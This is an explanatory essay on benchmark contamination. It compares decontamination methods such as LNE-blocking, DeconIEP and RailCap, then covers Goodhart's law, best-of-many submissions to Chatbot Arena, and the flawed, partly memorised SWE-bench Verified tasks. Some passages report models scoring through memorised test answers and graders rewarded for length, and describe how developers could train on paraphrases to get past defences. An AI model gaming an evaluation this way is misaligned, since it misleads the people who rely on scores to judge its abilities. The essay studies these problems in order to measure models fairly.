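TED, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses closeness to the greedy answer as a sign of memorisation. The evaluator samples about 50 answers to each question, discards those within a set number of edits of the greedy answer, and scores the rest. But correct solutions to an easy problem resemble each other even without memorisation, because there are few ways to write that half of 2 is 1 and that 2 plus 1 is 3.

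TED can fail badly when a model has memorised a lot. In *LNE-Blocking*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 on the GSM8K test questions for up to 20 epochs. The clean model solved 71.9 percent of them when sampling, and the most heavily contaminated versions solved 99.5 percent. TED reduced the score of those versions to 5.0 percent, because memorised solutions so dominated the samples that hardly any other correct answers were left to count.

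The paper's own method, LNE-blocking, has four steps:

1. The model answers the question greedily, and the evaluator calculates the average entropy of its token choices. Entropy is near zero when the model is sure of the next token, and higher when several tokens are plausible.
2. The evaluator turns this into an estimate of contamination: 1 − (average entropy) / 2.
3. The evaluator multiplies the estimate by a maximum for the benchmark, 7 for GSM8K and 4 for HumanEval, and rounds the result to get a number *n*.
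4. The model answers again, but may not use its top choice for any of the first *n* tokens. After that it continues greedily.

For example, if the average entropy is 0.6, the estimate is 0.7 and the model has to avoid its most probable token five times. This stops it from opening with the first words of the memorised solution, in the hope that it will work the problem out instead.

A model can also assign high probability to its words because the problem is easy for it, so blocking can lower the scores of clean models too. It lowered the clean Llama 3.1 from 55.5 to 47.5 percent on GSM8K and the clean CodeGen from 16.5 to 7.3 percent on HumanEval. The heavily contaminated Llama 3.1 fell from 99.3 to 48.8 percent on GSM8K, which is about 7 points below the clean model without blocking but only about 1 point above the clean model with it. Comparing models only after applying blocking to all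 of them would therefore work better for Llama 3.1, but it isn't reliable, because with blocking the clean Llama 2 scored 13.3 percent and the heavily contaminated ones scored 22.2.

Shortcut-neuron patching, from 2025, compares the contaminated model with a reference model to find neurons, the network's individual units, that seem to carry the memorised shortcut. It then alters the activity of those neurons during the test. This is risky because the same neurons may also contribute to the model's ordinary computation. Xie and colleagues developed a related method that suppresses the few dimensions in which a contaminated model's computation is concentrated. They report that this brings the model's reasoning closer to the base model's.

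### DeconIEP: small changes to the input

Before a language model processes a question, it turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. DeconIEP, which Chai and colleagues presented at the Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, adds a tiny amount to each of those numbers. The text and the model's parameters stay the same.

A small extra network, the generator, chooses the changes for each question. To train it, the evaluator needs a less contaminated reference model, usually the version before fine-tuning, and some questions from the same benchmark. Chai and colleagues used 400 questions that were not in the test. The generator learns to choose changes that make the contaminated model's output resemble the reference model's. The perturbation budget, normally 0.001, caps the size of each change.

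The training target is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Chai and colleagues prove that matching a clean model's distributions would also match its score:

Gap in average score ≤ √(average KL divergence / 2)

An average divergence of 0.02, for instance, would guarantee a gap of at most 10 points. The same proof bounds the average gap per question, so a generator that got close enough to a clean model would satisfy the stricter metrics too. In practice, the generator learns from a substitute for the clean model and from other questions. Chai and colleagues treat the theorem only as motivation.

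The table gives scores on leaked questions that each appeared three times in training. A perfect defence would return every model's score to its value in the clean column.

| Benchmark and model | Clean | Contaminated | TED | Neuron patching | DeconIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, LLaMA-3 | 47.4 | 98.6 | 96.6 | 81.8 | 53.6 |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral | 28.7 | 97.6 | 53.5 | 66.8 | 53.3 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 | 55.5 | 97.6 | 88.0 | 68.4 | 62.0 |
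| MMLU, LLaMA-3 | 57.6 | 92.1 | 86.4 | 69.0 | 74.1 |
| MMLU, Mistral | 45.1 | 89.2 | 22.4 | 38.0 | 45.8 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 | 67.0 | 90.5 | 83.7 | 41.6 | 78.5 |

DeconIEP comes closest to the clean score in five of the six rows, but the inflation it leaves varies a lot. For Mistral, it leaves less than 1 point on MMLU and almost 25 points on TruthfulQA.

Chai and colleagues also checked whether the defences harm a model's legitimate performance. They contaminated each model with one benchmark, then applied the defence while testing the model on the other, which had not leaked. DeconIEP lowered scores by 0.9 to 4.1 points, and neuron patching lowered them by 5.7 to 25.6.

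A larger perturbation budget removes more contamination but does more damage. These are the results for LLaMA-3, in percentage points:

| Budget | Inflation left, TruthfulQA | Loss on clean task | Inflation left, MMLU | Loss on clean task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 51.2 | 0.0 | 34.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.0001 | 22.6 | 2.4 | 21.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 16.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.003 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
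| 0.01 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 10.2 |

### RailCap: stepping off the memorised path

The methods so far decide in advance what is contaminated, whether that means particular answers, questions or neurons, and a wrong guess either leaves the inflation in place or damages real ability. In August 2026, Hou and colleagues proposed RailCap, which makes the decision again at every token. They had noticed that where a clean and a contaminated model diverge, the clean model's next token is the contaminated model's second choice about half the time. RailCap therefore raises the second choice's chances whenever the model returns to the path of its greedy answer:

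1. The contaminated model answers the question greedily, and the program records the answer.
2. The program lists every run of four consecutive tokens in that answer, together with the token that came next.
3. The model starts a new, sampled answer. Before each token, the program checks whether the last four tokens match a run on the list.
4. If they match, the program looks up the token that came next in the recorded answer. If that token is the model's current favourite, the program lowers its probability to equal that of the second choice. If nothing matches, the program changes nothing.
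5. The model samples its next token, and the program returns to step 3 until the answer is complete.

Suppose the recorded answer to the robe problem ends "so the total is 3", and the model has written "so the total is" in a new answer. For simplicity, count each word as one token. The model gives "3" a probability of 90 percent, "4" 6 percent, and everything else 4 percent combined. RailCap lowers "3" to the level of "4", and after rescaling, each has a 37.5 percent chance. This disrupts recitation, but it would reduce the chance of the correct answer just as much for a model that had calculated the total and phrased it the same way.

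The rule also needs an answer of at least five tokens, because the list is empty for anything shorter. It therefore does nothing on a multiple-choice test where the model replies with a single letter.

### Do these methods restore individual answers?

Hou and colleagues compared RailCap with three of the other methods on a Llama 2 model trained on half of the GSM8K test questions. The final column shows SA-PPG, which averages the per-question gaps across levels of difficulty. Lower values are better in every column.

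| Method | Gap in average accuracy | Leftover inflation | Collateral damage | SA-PPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.319 | 0.352 | 0.028 | 0.326 |
| TED | 0.281 | 0.320 | 0.034 | 0.325 |
| LNE-blocking | 0.024 | 0.104 | 0.084 | 0.293 |
| Neuron patching | 0.181 | 0.209 | 0.031 | 0.248 |
| RailCap | 0.073 | 0.121 | 0.042 | 0.191 |

LNE-blocking looks almost perfect on average accuracy, with a gap of 0.0235, but its SA-PPG of 0.2932 is barely better than the 0.3261 for no treatment. The inflation it fails to remove and the damage it does nearly cancel in the average. Much of the damage must also fall on questions that the clean model usually solves, which are rare for Llama 2 but count heavily in SA-PPG. The result is more credible because the same two researchers led the development of both LNE-blocking and RailCap, so they are criticising their own earlier method.

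RailCap does best, but it removes only about two-fifths of the untreated gap, leaving 0.1914. Noise explains some of the remaining gap, but not most of it. Even a perfect defence would not reach zero, because two batches of 50 answers from the same model would differ by about 0.06 on average if its solve probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

The researchers repeated the test with Gemma and Pythia models, and with models trained on paraphrases of the questions. RailCap had the lowest SA-PPG in all six settings, but outside the Llama 2 example above it removed only 18 to 27 percent of the gap. LNE-blocking was worse than no treatment for all three models trained on paraphrases. These models were not trained on the original wording, so their entropy was probably a less reliable sign of what they had memorised.

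RailCap also has a trade-off. If a single matching token triggers the rule, most of the inflation disappears, but almost all of the remaining error is damage, and SA-PPG rises to 0.243. Banning the memorised token instead of lowering it to second place raises SA-PPG to 0.219. Varying the required match length between three and seven tokens makes little difference.

Chai and colleagues judged DeconIEP only by gaps in average scores, the kind of measure on which LNE-blocking looked almost perfect. Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) then tested it question by question in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*. They split MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into halves and trained the contaminated model on one half and the clean model on the other. Both models therefore trained on the same kind of question and differed only in the specific questions used.

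DeconIEP lowered a small Llama 3.2 model's accuracy on the leaked half from 60.6 to 42.7 percent, close to the clean model's 43.4. But the probability the treated model gave to the correct option still differed from the clean model's by an average of 0.219 per question, compared with 0.231 before treatment. The KL divergence fell from 0.84 to 0.62, where the formula above guarantees only that the gap is below 56 points. On the half that had not leaked, accuracy fell from 42.2 to 32.0 percent.

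The clean reference in this test was an average over five training runs, and the paper doesn't report how far a single clean run would differ from it, so some of the 0.219 may be ordinary variation between runs. Such variation is less likely to explain the 10-point loss on the unleaked questions. That loss is also much larger than the losses Chai and colleagues found, perhaps because they looked for damage on a different benchmark.

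### Correcting a model without a clean reference

Sun, Zhan and Gales propose a method that needs no clean model. It uses several versions of the contaminated model, trained on the same data in different orders. They expect the versions to disagree about a memorised answer, because it depends on when each version saw the question, and to agree about an answer that many examples support.

For each question, the method calculates σ, the standard deviation across versions of the probability given to the correct option. It then multiplies that probability by a correction factor:

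Correction factor = 1 − 2σ

Suppose four versions give the correct option a probability of 0.9 and a fifth gives it 0.4. Then σ is 0.2 and the factor is 0.6. A version that gave the correct option 0.9 now gives it 0.54, and the other options share the remaining 0.46 in their old proportions. If all five versions gave 0.9, the probabilities would stay the same.

With this correction, the Llama model scored 43.7 percent on the leaked half of MMLU-Pro, and the average difference per question fell from 0.231 to 0.148, a much better result than DeconIEP's. A variant changes the model itself by training it further with the corrected probabilities as targets. After this training, the model scored 52.1 percent on the leaked half.

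The correction uses the answer key and can only lower the probability of the right answer, so it also penalises a model whose uncertainty has nothing to do with contamination. Across two models and two benchmarks, it lowered accuracy on unleaked questions by 5.8 to 18.5 points, although Sun, Zhan and Gales write that their methods preserve performance on uncontaminated data. The smaller losses came from not correcting answers with a probability below 0.5, which also left more of the score inflation in place.

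The method also replaces one demanding requirement with another, because the developer has to supply several versions of the model. This is practical if the leak happened during a short fine-tuning stage, because the versions can then be small add-on modules. If it happened during initial training, the developer would presumably have to repeat that training several times.

### Whose ability does the corrected score measure?

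One can object that a corrected score describes a model nobody uses, because people will use the model as released, without blocked words or altered embeddings. Defenders of these methods can reply that the score is meant to estimate what the model would have achieved without the leak, so an odd procedure is acceptable if the estimate is accurate.

That reply is reasonable, but it requires the correction to be accurate, which the evaluator usually cannot check. Every method has a setting that trades leftover inflation against damage, such as DeconIEP's budget or the number of matching tokens in RailCap. Choosing the best value requires knowing the clean score, which is what the method is supposed to find. A setting that works on one benchmark may not suit another. DeconIEP's normal budget left 6.2 points of inflation for LLaMA-3 on TruthfulQA and 16.5 on MMLU. An evaluator could also adjust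 the budget to get close to a score they wanted.

Methods that use a reference model may also remove real skill. DeconIEP makes a model behave more like its reference, an earlier version of the same model. If fine-tuning taught the model to reason better, the earlier version lacks that improvement, and DeconIEP cannot distinguish the improvement from memorised answers. If the two versions were made to behave identically, the method would reproduce the earlier version's score, which an evaluator could get more easily by testing that version directly.

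Chai and colleagues' experiment could show little of this problem, because their clean models had been fine-tuned only on general instruction data and had gained little skill specific to the benchmarks. The models in the MMLU-Pro experiment had been trained on thousands of questions like those in the benchmark, unlike the original model, which DeconIEP used as its reference. That may be why DeconIEP lowered their scores by 10 points on questions they had not been trained on.

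Whether such a loss counts as damage depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. In Chai and colleagues' experiment, DeconIEP lowered LLaMA-3's score on TruthfulQA questions that had not leaked from 92.8 to 55.3 percent, close to the clean model's 45.2. They count this as success because the contaminated model's gain came from training on other questions in the same benchmark. But if that training taught the model to avoid popular misconceptions in general, part of the gain was an improvement in what TruthfulQA is meant to measure.

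All of these methods are limited by the access to the model that they require. TED needs only sampled answers, but LNE-blocking and RailCap need control over how the model chooses each token, and DeconIEP and neuron patching need both the model's parameters and a reference model. For the leading closed models, only the developer could apply most of these methods. The experiments described here used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

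### Giving every model the same practice

An evaluator can give every model the same advantage instead of taking it away from one. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) propose training every model on the same task before testing it. They address practice on a type of question, which they consider legitimate, rather than leaked test questions. They compare this practice to altitude training, which gave runners an edge at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became something everyone could do.

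They tested 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted this equation:

Accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, *c* is the point at which a model starts to beat guessing, and *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. So θ is the newer models' lead over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

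The researchers then trained every model for three epochs on the same practice material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant. To check whether practice explained the newer models' lead, the researchers trained only some of the older models on practice material, which gave those models a similar lead. Training all the older models further on practice material removed it.

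The newer models' advantage on multiple-choice tests seems to depend largely on the format. They had no significant lead on ARC when the researchers took each model's answer to be the option it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. A large lead appeared when the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, and the lead on MMLU disappeared when they removed the lettered list. Memorised MMLU questions could not easily explain this pattern. Giving the models equal practice therefore removes a difference that MMLU, as a test of knowledge, was never meant to measure.

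The case is less clear for GSM8K. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches a model some arithmetic reasoning as well as the format. If newer models were better at arithmetic because they had already trained this way, giving every model the same training removes a real difference in the ability that GSM8K measures. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings, and one moved by 21.

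Equal practice should even out the gains from shallow generalisation, since every model can learn how a benchmark's questions usually work. It is less likely to remove memorised answers. A model that has memorised "3" as the answer to the robe problem may still know it after practising on other problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test models with deliberately leaked questions.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training each model on each benchmark's own practice set. They measured how closely the benchmarks' model rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88 percent of the time on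 average, up from 76 percent.

Agreement is useful to someone choosing a model to adapt, because a ranking on one task then predicts the ranking on others. But it also suggests that each benchmark measures less that is specific to its own subject. After practice, a single factor accounted for 86 percent of the variation in scores, up from 70 percent. The researchers call a model's performance after equal practice its "model potential" and recommend reporting it alongside the ordinary score, which remains the better guide to a model that people will use as released.

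Equal practice partly restores GSM8K's original test procedure. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained their models on the benchmark's practice problems before testing them. An evaluator who did the same today would get scores more comparable with those from 2021, as long as the test answers had not leaked. However, evaluators need permission to fine-tune the models, which some commercial developers don't readily give, and many newer benchmarks have no practice problems.

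## What happens once developers optimise for the defended benchmark?

In most experiments so far, researchers tested a defence on models they had contaminated without the defence in mind. Developers can read the paper that introduces a defence, and they have reason to, because customers and investors pay attention to benchmark scores. A defence that works at first may stop working once developers prepare for it.

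### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces it to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". For a benchmark, the regularity is that more able models score higher. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways optimising for a measure can break its link with the goal.

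Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, so it happens even if nobody games the test. Suppose models' abilities average 60 points with a standard deviation of 5, and a 200-question test adds random error with a standard deviation of about 3.5. A model that scores 70 then has an expected ability of only about 66.7, because high scorers tend to be lucky as well as able.

With errors like these, picking the top scorer still picks an able model on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the outcome can be much worse if very large errors are more common than very large differences in the goal itself. A higher score can then go with a lower true value among the highest scores. Contamination can produce roughly this kind of error, since a leak may add nothing to most models' scores and 40 points to a few.

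In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between score and ability holds for ordinary scores but fails at extreme ones. Suppose 2 percent of a benchmark's answer key is wrong. A higher score between 40 and 90 percent is good evidence of more ability. But a model that solves every question correctly scores 98 percent, so one that scores 100 percent has probably memorised the errors.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes something that correlates with ability but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length. On a benchmark with such a grader, a developer could raise a model's score by making its answers longer without improving them.

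Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly untrue story of colonial officials in India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. An evaluator wants to know which model is better, while a developer wants its own model to rank first. If the evaluator publishes a method for rewriting questions, the developer can use it to produce training data.

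### A model with two developers

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark score as the sum of a model's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. The bias includes both contamination and deliberate optimisation for the test. Leaving out the noise gives a simple model of a defended benchmark:

Score = ability + (1 − *r*) × preparation gain

The preparation gain is everything a model gains from material specific to the test, including remembered answers and shallow generalisation. The defence removes a share *r* of this gain. Suppose developer A's model has an ability of 60 and a preparation gain of 15, while developer B's has an ability of 65 and no preparation gain.

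| Situation | A's score | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model has prepared | 60 | 65 | B |
| A has prepared for the original benchmark | 75 | 65 | A |
| A defence removes 80% of the gain | 63 | 65 | B |
| A trains on questions made with the published rewriting method | 75 | 65 | A |

In the fourth row, A recovers all 12 points that the defence removed, but it would regain the lead by recovering more than 2.

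A defence based on rewording seems easy to get around. Yang and colleagues found that training on reworded questions can help a model almost as much as training on the originals. A developer can also have a language model write twenty versions of each question and train its own model on them, so that the evaluator's version is one more paraphrase of a question the model has already seen.

Researchers who tested only a fixed contaminated model would miss all of this. They would compare the second and third rows and correctly report that the defence removes 80 percent of the gain. The resistance metric has the same limitation, because it describes a model trained on the original questions. To cover adaptation, researchers would need to train another copy of the clean model on the rewriting method's output and measure resistance for that copy too. This would require much more training, because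 Sun and colleagues could use one contaminated model for all twenty strategies, whereas an adaptive test would need a separately trained model for each.

Some defences remain useful even when developers know how they work. If a publisher tossed a coin to choose each answer, developers who know this still don't know how the coins landed, so the ceiling on a capped benchmark holds until the answer key leaks. Regenerating questions from templates is an intermediate case. A developer who has the templates can produce unlimited practice problems, and a model trained on them may learn arithmetic in general or only how to solve those hundred templates. Inference-time methods that look for a fixed, memorised solution are probably vulnerable to training on many differently worded solutions, although researchers would have to test this for each method.

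Evaluators can write new questions each time developers catch up. Esposito and Zhang argue that this becomes steadily more expensive, because only questions near the limit of what the best models can do still distinguish between them, and few experts can write such questions.

### Training on reworded questions

Developers already use rewording to make training data, for reasons unrelated to evading a defence. Soofi S's developers paraphrased the training portions of benchmarks, and accidentally trained the model on GPQA questions as a result. The paraphrases made up only about 0.05 percent of the data for the later stage of training. The model's paper, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, cites similar data in the training of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3.

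The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the original results of 13 July put Soofi S 9.6 points ahead of Nemotron 3 Nano on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. The two models have the same architecture and scored about the same on comparable tests. Soofi S scored 75.9 percent to Nemotron's 74.8 on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, and 51.4 to 51.6 on MMLU-Pro. Most of Soofi S's GPQA lead therefore probably came from the leaked questions.

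By 24 July the developers had disclosed the leak. An audit found that test questions from three other benchmarks had entered the training data in the same way, though the developers had not reported scores on those benchmarks. They now check each benchmark against a list of genuine training portions, which addresses the cause. They also search the training data for runs of words that match test questions, but this search would miss many paraphrases.

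Nobody was using a reworded GPQA as a defence against contamination at the time, but if an evaluator had, Soofi S would have been answering paraphrases of questions it had already seen in paraphrase.

According to *Made in Hungary* (2026), the developers of the Hungarian model ChatPULI openly reported that they had put 7,344 prompts from HuLU, a collection of Hungarian benchmarks, into its fine-tuning data. They attributed part of the model's improvement to this exposure.

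### Choosing the best of many submissions

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, has no fixed set of questions to leak. Visitors type in whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64 percent of contests against it.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that developers can optimise for Chatbot Arena too. They found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

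The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, which is regressional Goodhart again. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise. That is right, but a developer who publishes the higher of two scores is exploiting that noise.

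The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena correctly objects that such figures depend on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. The best of 10 scores drawn from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. The 100-point gain therefore implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the 50-point gain implies only about 27.

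LMArena itself estimates that the gain is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. The estimate is plausible if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the highest score among 50 identical models would be about 14 points too high.

However, developers normally test variants that differ. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059. New votes would not remove a real difference like this. LMArena considers testing variants a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is true if the leaderboard is meant to measure what its visitors prefer. If it is meant to measure general usefulness, a developer may be choosing the variant that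 best suits this group of visitors, and new votes from the same group would only confirm the choice.

Developers can also train on the visitors' prompts, which they collect whenever their models take part. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. About 7 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

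To measure the value of this data, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates are against Llama 3.1 8B:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

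Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the result does not show what would happen on the real leaderboard. The comparison with MMLU is also weak evidence for their conclusion, because a model could become much better at answering people's questions without improving on a multiple-choice exam. Testing on prompts from people who do not use the Arena would have been a better check.

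LMArena says that any developer may test several variants, and that it will mark some scores as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes after its release. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to limit the number of private variants and publish every score. LMArena's first reply on social media disappointed the software developer Simon Willison because it did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best.

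### Score inflation in schools

Education researchers have studied the same problem for decades. Daniel Koretz of Harvard uses the term score inflation for gains on a test that exceed gains in learning. In a 1991 study, he and his colleagues examined an American school district that had replaced one mathematics test with another. Third-grade scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then returned to their old level within four years. The researchers then gave pupils the old test again, and scores on it had fallen by about half a school year. Pupils had apparently improved at whichever test their teachers were preparing them for.

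Such preparation works because tests are predictable. If an exam always asks about slope with a graph of a straight line, teachers can drill pupils on that kind of graph. This needn't be cheating, and some of it teaches real mathematics. In a related example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which may weaken the correlation between scores on two tests even if the pupils are no worse off.

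The usual way to detect inflation is an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared for. Koretz and others have also proposed building the audit into the exam by including some questions that test the same content but avoid the usual patterns. Schools that have coached their pupils should do unusually badly on these questions compared with the routine ones.

An AI benchmark could do the same. Suppose the audit questions are 4 points harder for everyone, and A's preparation doesn't help with them at all:

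| | Routine questions | Audit questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 75 | 56 | 19 |
| Developer B | 65 | 61 | 4 |

The gaps differ by 15 points, which is exactly A's preparation gain. The audit questions can be harder than the routine ones, as long as the extra difficulty affects both models about equally. But if both developers had prepared to the same degree, the gaps would match, and the comparison wouldn't detect the preparation. The evaluator must also keep changing the audit questions, or developers will prepare for those too.

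### Evidence that rankings survive

Machine learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, choosing new designs by how well earlier ones scored. In theory, this could raise scores without any real improvement. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions that reports only a total score, someone could submit 100 sets of random answers, keep the sets that scored above 50 percent, and answer each question by a majority vote among them. The result would score about 57 percent on that test, even though all the submitted answers were random. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes a general version of this attack, whose advantage grows with the square root of the ratio of submissions to questions.

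In practice, the damage seems to have been small. Much of the evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that runs prediction contests. Contestants see their scores on one test set throughout the contest, and a second, unused set decides the winner. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) stated that comparing scores on the two sets often reveals significant overfitting, and cited discussions on Kaggle's blog and forums. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a later study, which made this comparison systematically across about a hundred contests, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The later result deserves more weight because people are more likely to write about contests in which the rankings collapsed.

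Results in image recognition are similar. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, scores fell but the order of the models hardly changed. One reason may be ImageNet's large number of categories. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), an analyst could in principle overfit to the test set with relatively few submissions, but having many categories makes this harder.

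Moritz Hardt, who helped develop the equal-practice method, has made the general case for rankings. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) accepts that competition encourages gaming and that test scores can misrepresent what models can do. But according to Agenda Bookshop's description of the book, he finds that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the evaluation of each one. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) says he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

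In the two-developer model, inflated scores can still produce the correct ranking. If B also prepares and gains 15 points, A scores 75 and B scores 80. Both scores are far too high, but B is rightly first. If B gains only 8 points, A wrongly leads by 75 to 73. In general, the ranking is correct as long as the developers' gains from preparation differ by less than their abilities do.

The research on reused test sets mostly concerns cases where this condition is easy to meet. Everyone could see the same scores, and each score revealed little. A total on a test of 1,319 questions can take only 1,320 values, so each submission gives a developer at most about 10 bits of information. Training on the questions and answers gives the model every answer at once. The Kaggle results are therefore reassuring about developers who choose between designs by their GSM8K scores, but they provide little evidence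 about a model that has memorised GSM8K. Even for ordinary reuse, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that no earlier study had isolated what happens when every model in a comparison is tuned on the test set.

There is also direct evidence that some language models have been prepared more than others. The GSM8K rankings that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined changed considerably after the models were given equal extra practice. The order would have changed much less if the models had already been equally prepared and had responded similarly to the practice.

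Rankings are probably trustworthy when models differ greatly in ability, or when their developers had similar access to the test. They are least trustworthy among the leading models, whose scores are often so close, as on MATH-500, that a small difference in preparation decides the order.

Some comparisons depend on the scores themselves, even when the ranking is perfectly stable. If models A and B both gain 15 points from preparation, a customer choosing between them still picks the better one. But someone who compared either score with an uncontaminated result from 2021 would overestimate the progress since then by 15 points.

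## Is the original benchmark's measurement worth preserving?

High fidelity is desirable only if the original benchmark measured its construct well. That seems a reasonable assumption for GSM8K. Bean and colleagues, who use it as a worked example, call it generally valid for grade-school maths but want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning. The assumption was wrong for SWE-bench Verified, the standard programming benchmark until early 2026.

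### The faults in SWE-bench Verified

A SWE-bench task starts from a bug report or feature request that programmers have already dealt with in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own fix, which must pass hidden tests from the project. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a more reliable subset of 500 tasks, which OpenAI selected from 1,699 original tasks that engineers had reviewed.

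Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. The company selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or 82 tasks:

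- In 49 tasks, the tests insist on details that the report never mentions. One report asks a diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests check for extra behaviour. One report describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests cover three.
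- The other 7 have miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 tended to fail. For the same reason, the audit was unlikely to find tests that are too lenient. But the 82 tasks are 16.4 percent of the 500. If none of them could be passed without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6 percent, not far above the best reported score.

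OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included memorized information about roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise over the previous six months. The model may have solved some of them by guessing the missing details.

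OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task, changing its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly after seeing a snippet of the report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of the report and the fix from only a task's identification number. These examples are convincing evidence of exposure. But OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks each model could reproduce from memory, or an estimate of how much exposure raised scores, so the size of the effect can't be determined from these examples.

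### What a faithful rewrite would have kept

If an evaluator had defended SWE-bench Verified by rewording the reports, the request about type hints still wouldn't mention `get_annotation`. A clean model that writes a correct fix under another name would fail both versions, so the task would count towards high fidelity. A contaminated model that remembers the name would pass both. The rewording would preserve both the faulty test and the advantage of having seen the answer.

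Adding the function's name to the report would fix the task, but fidelity would fall because the clean model would now pass a task it had failed. If repairs like this turned all 82 faulty tasks from failures into passes, fidelity would be 0.836. The rewriting strategy ITD had the same score on MMLU, where it counted as evidence of damage.

### How SWE-bench Pro has fared

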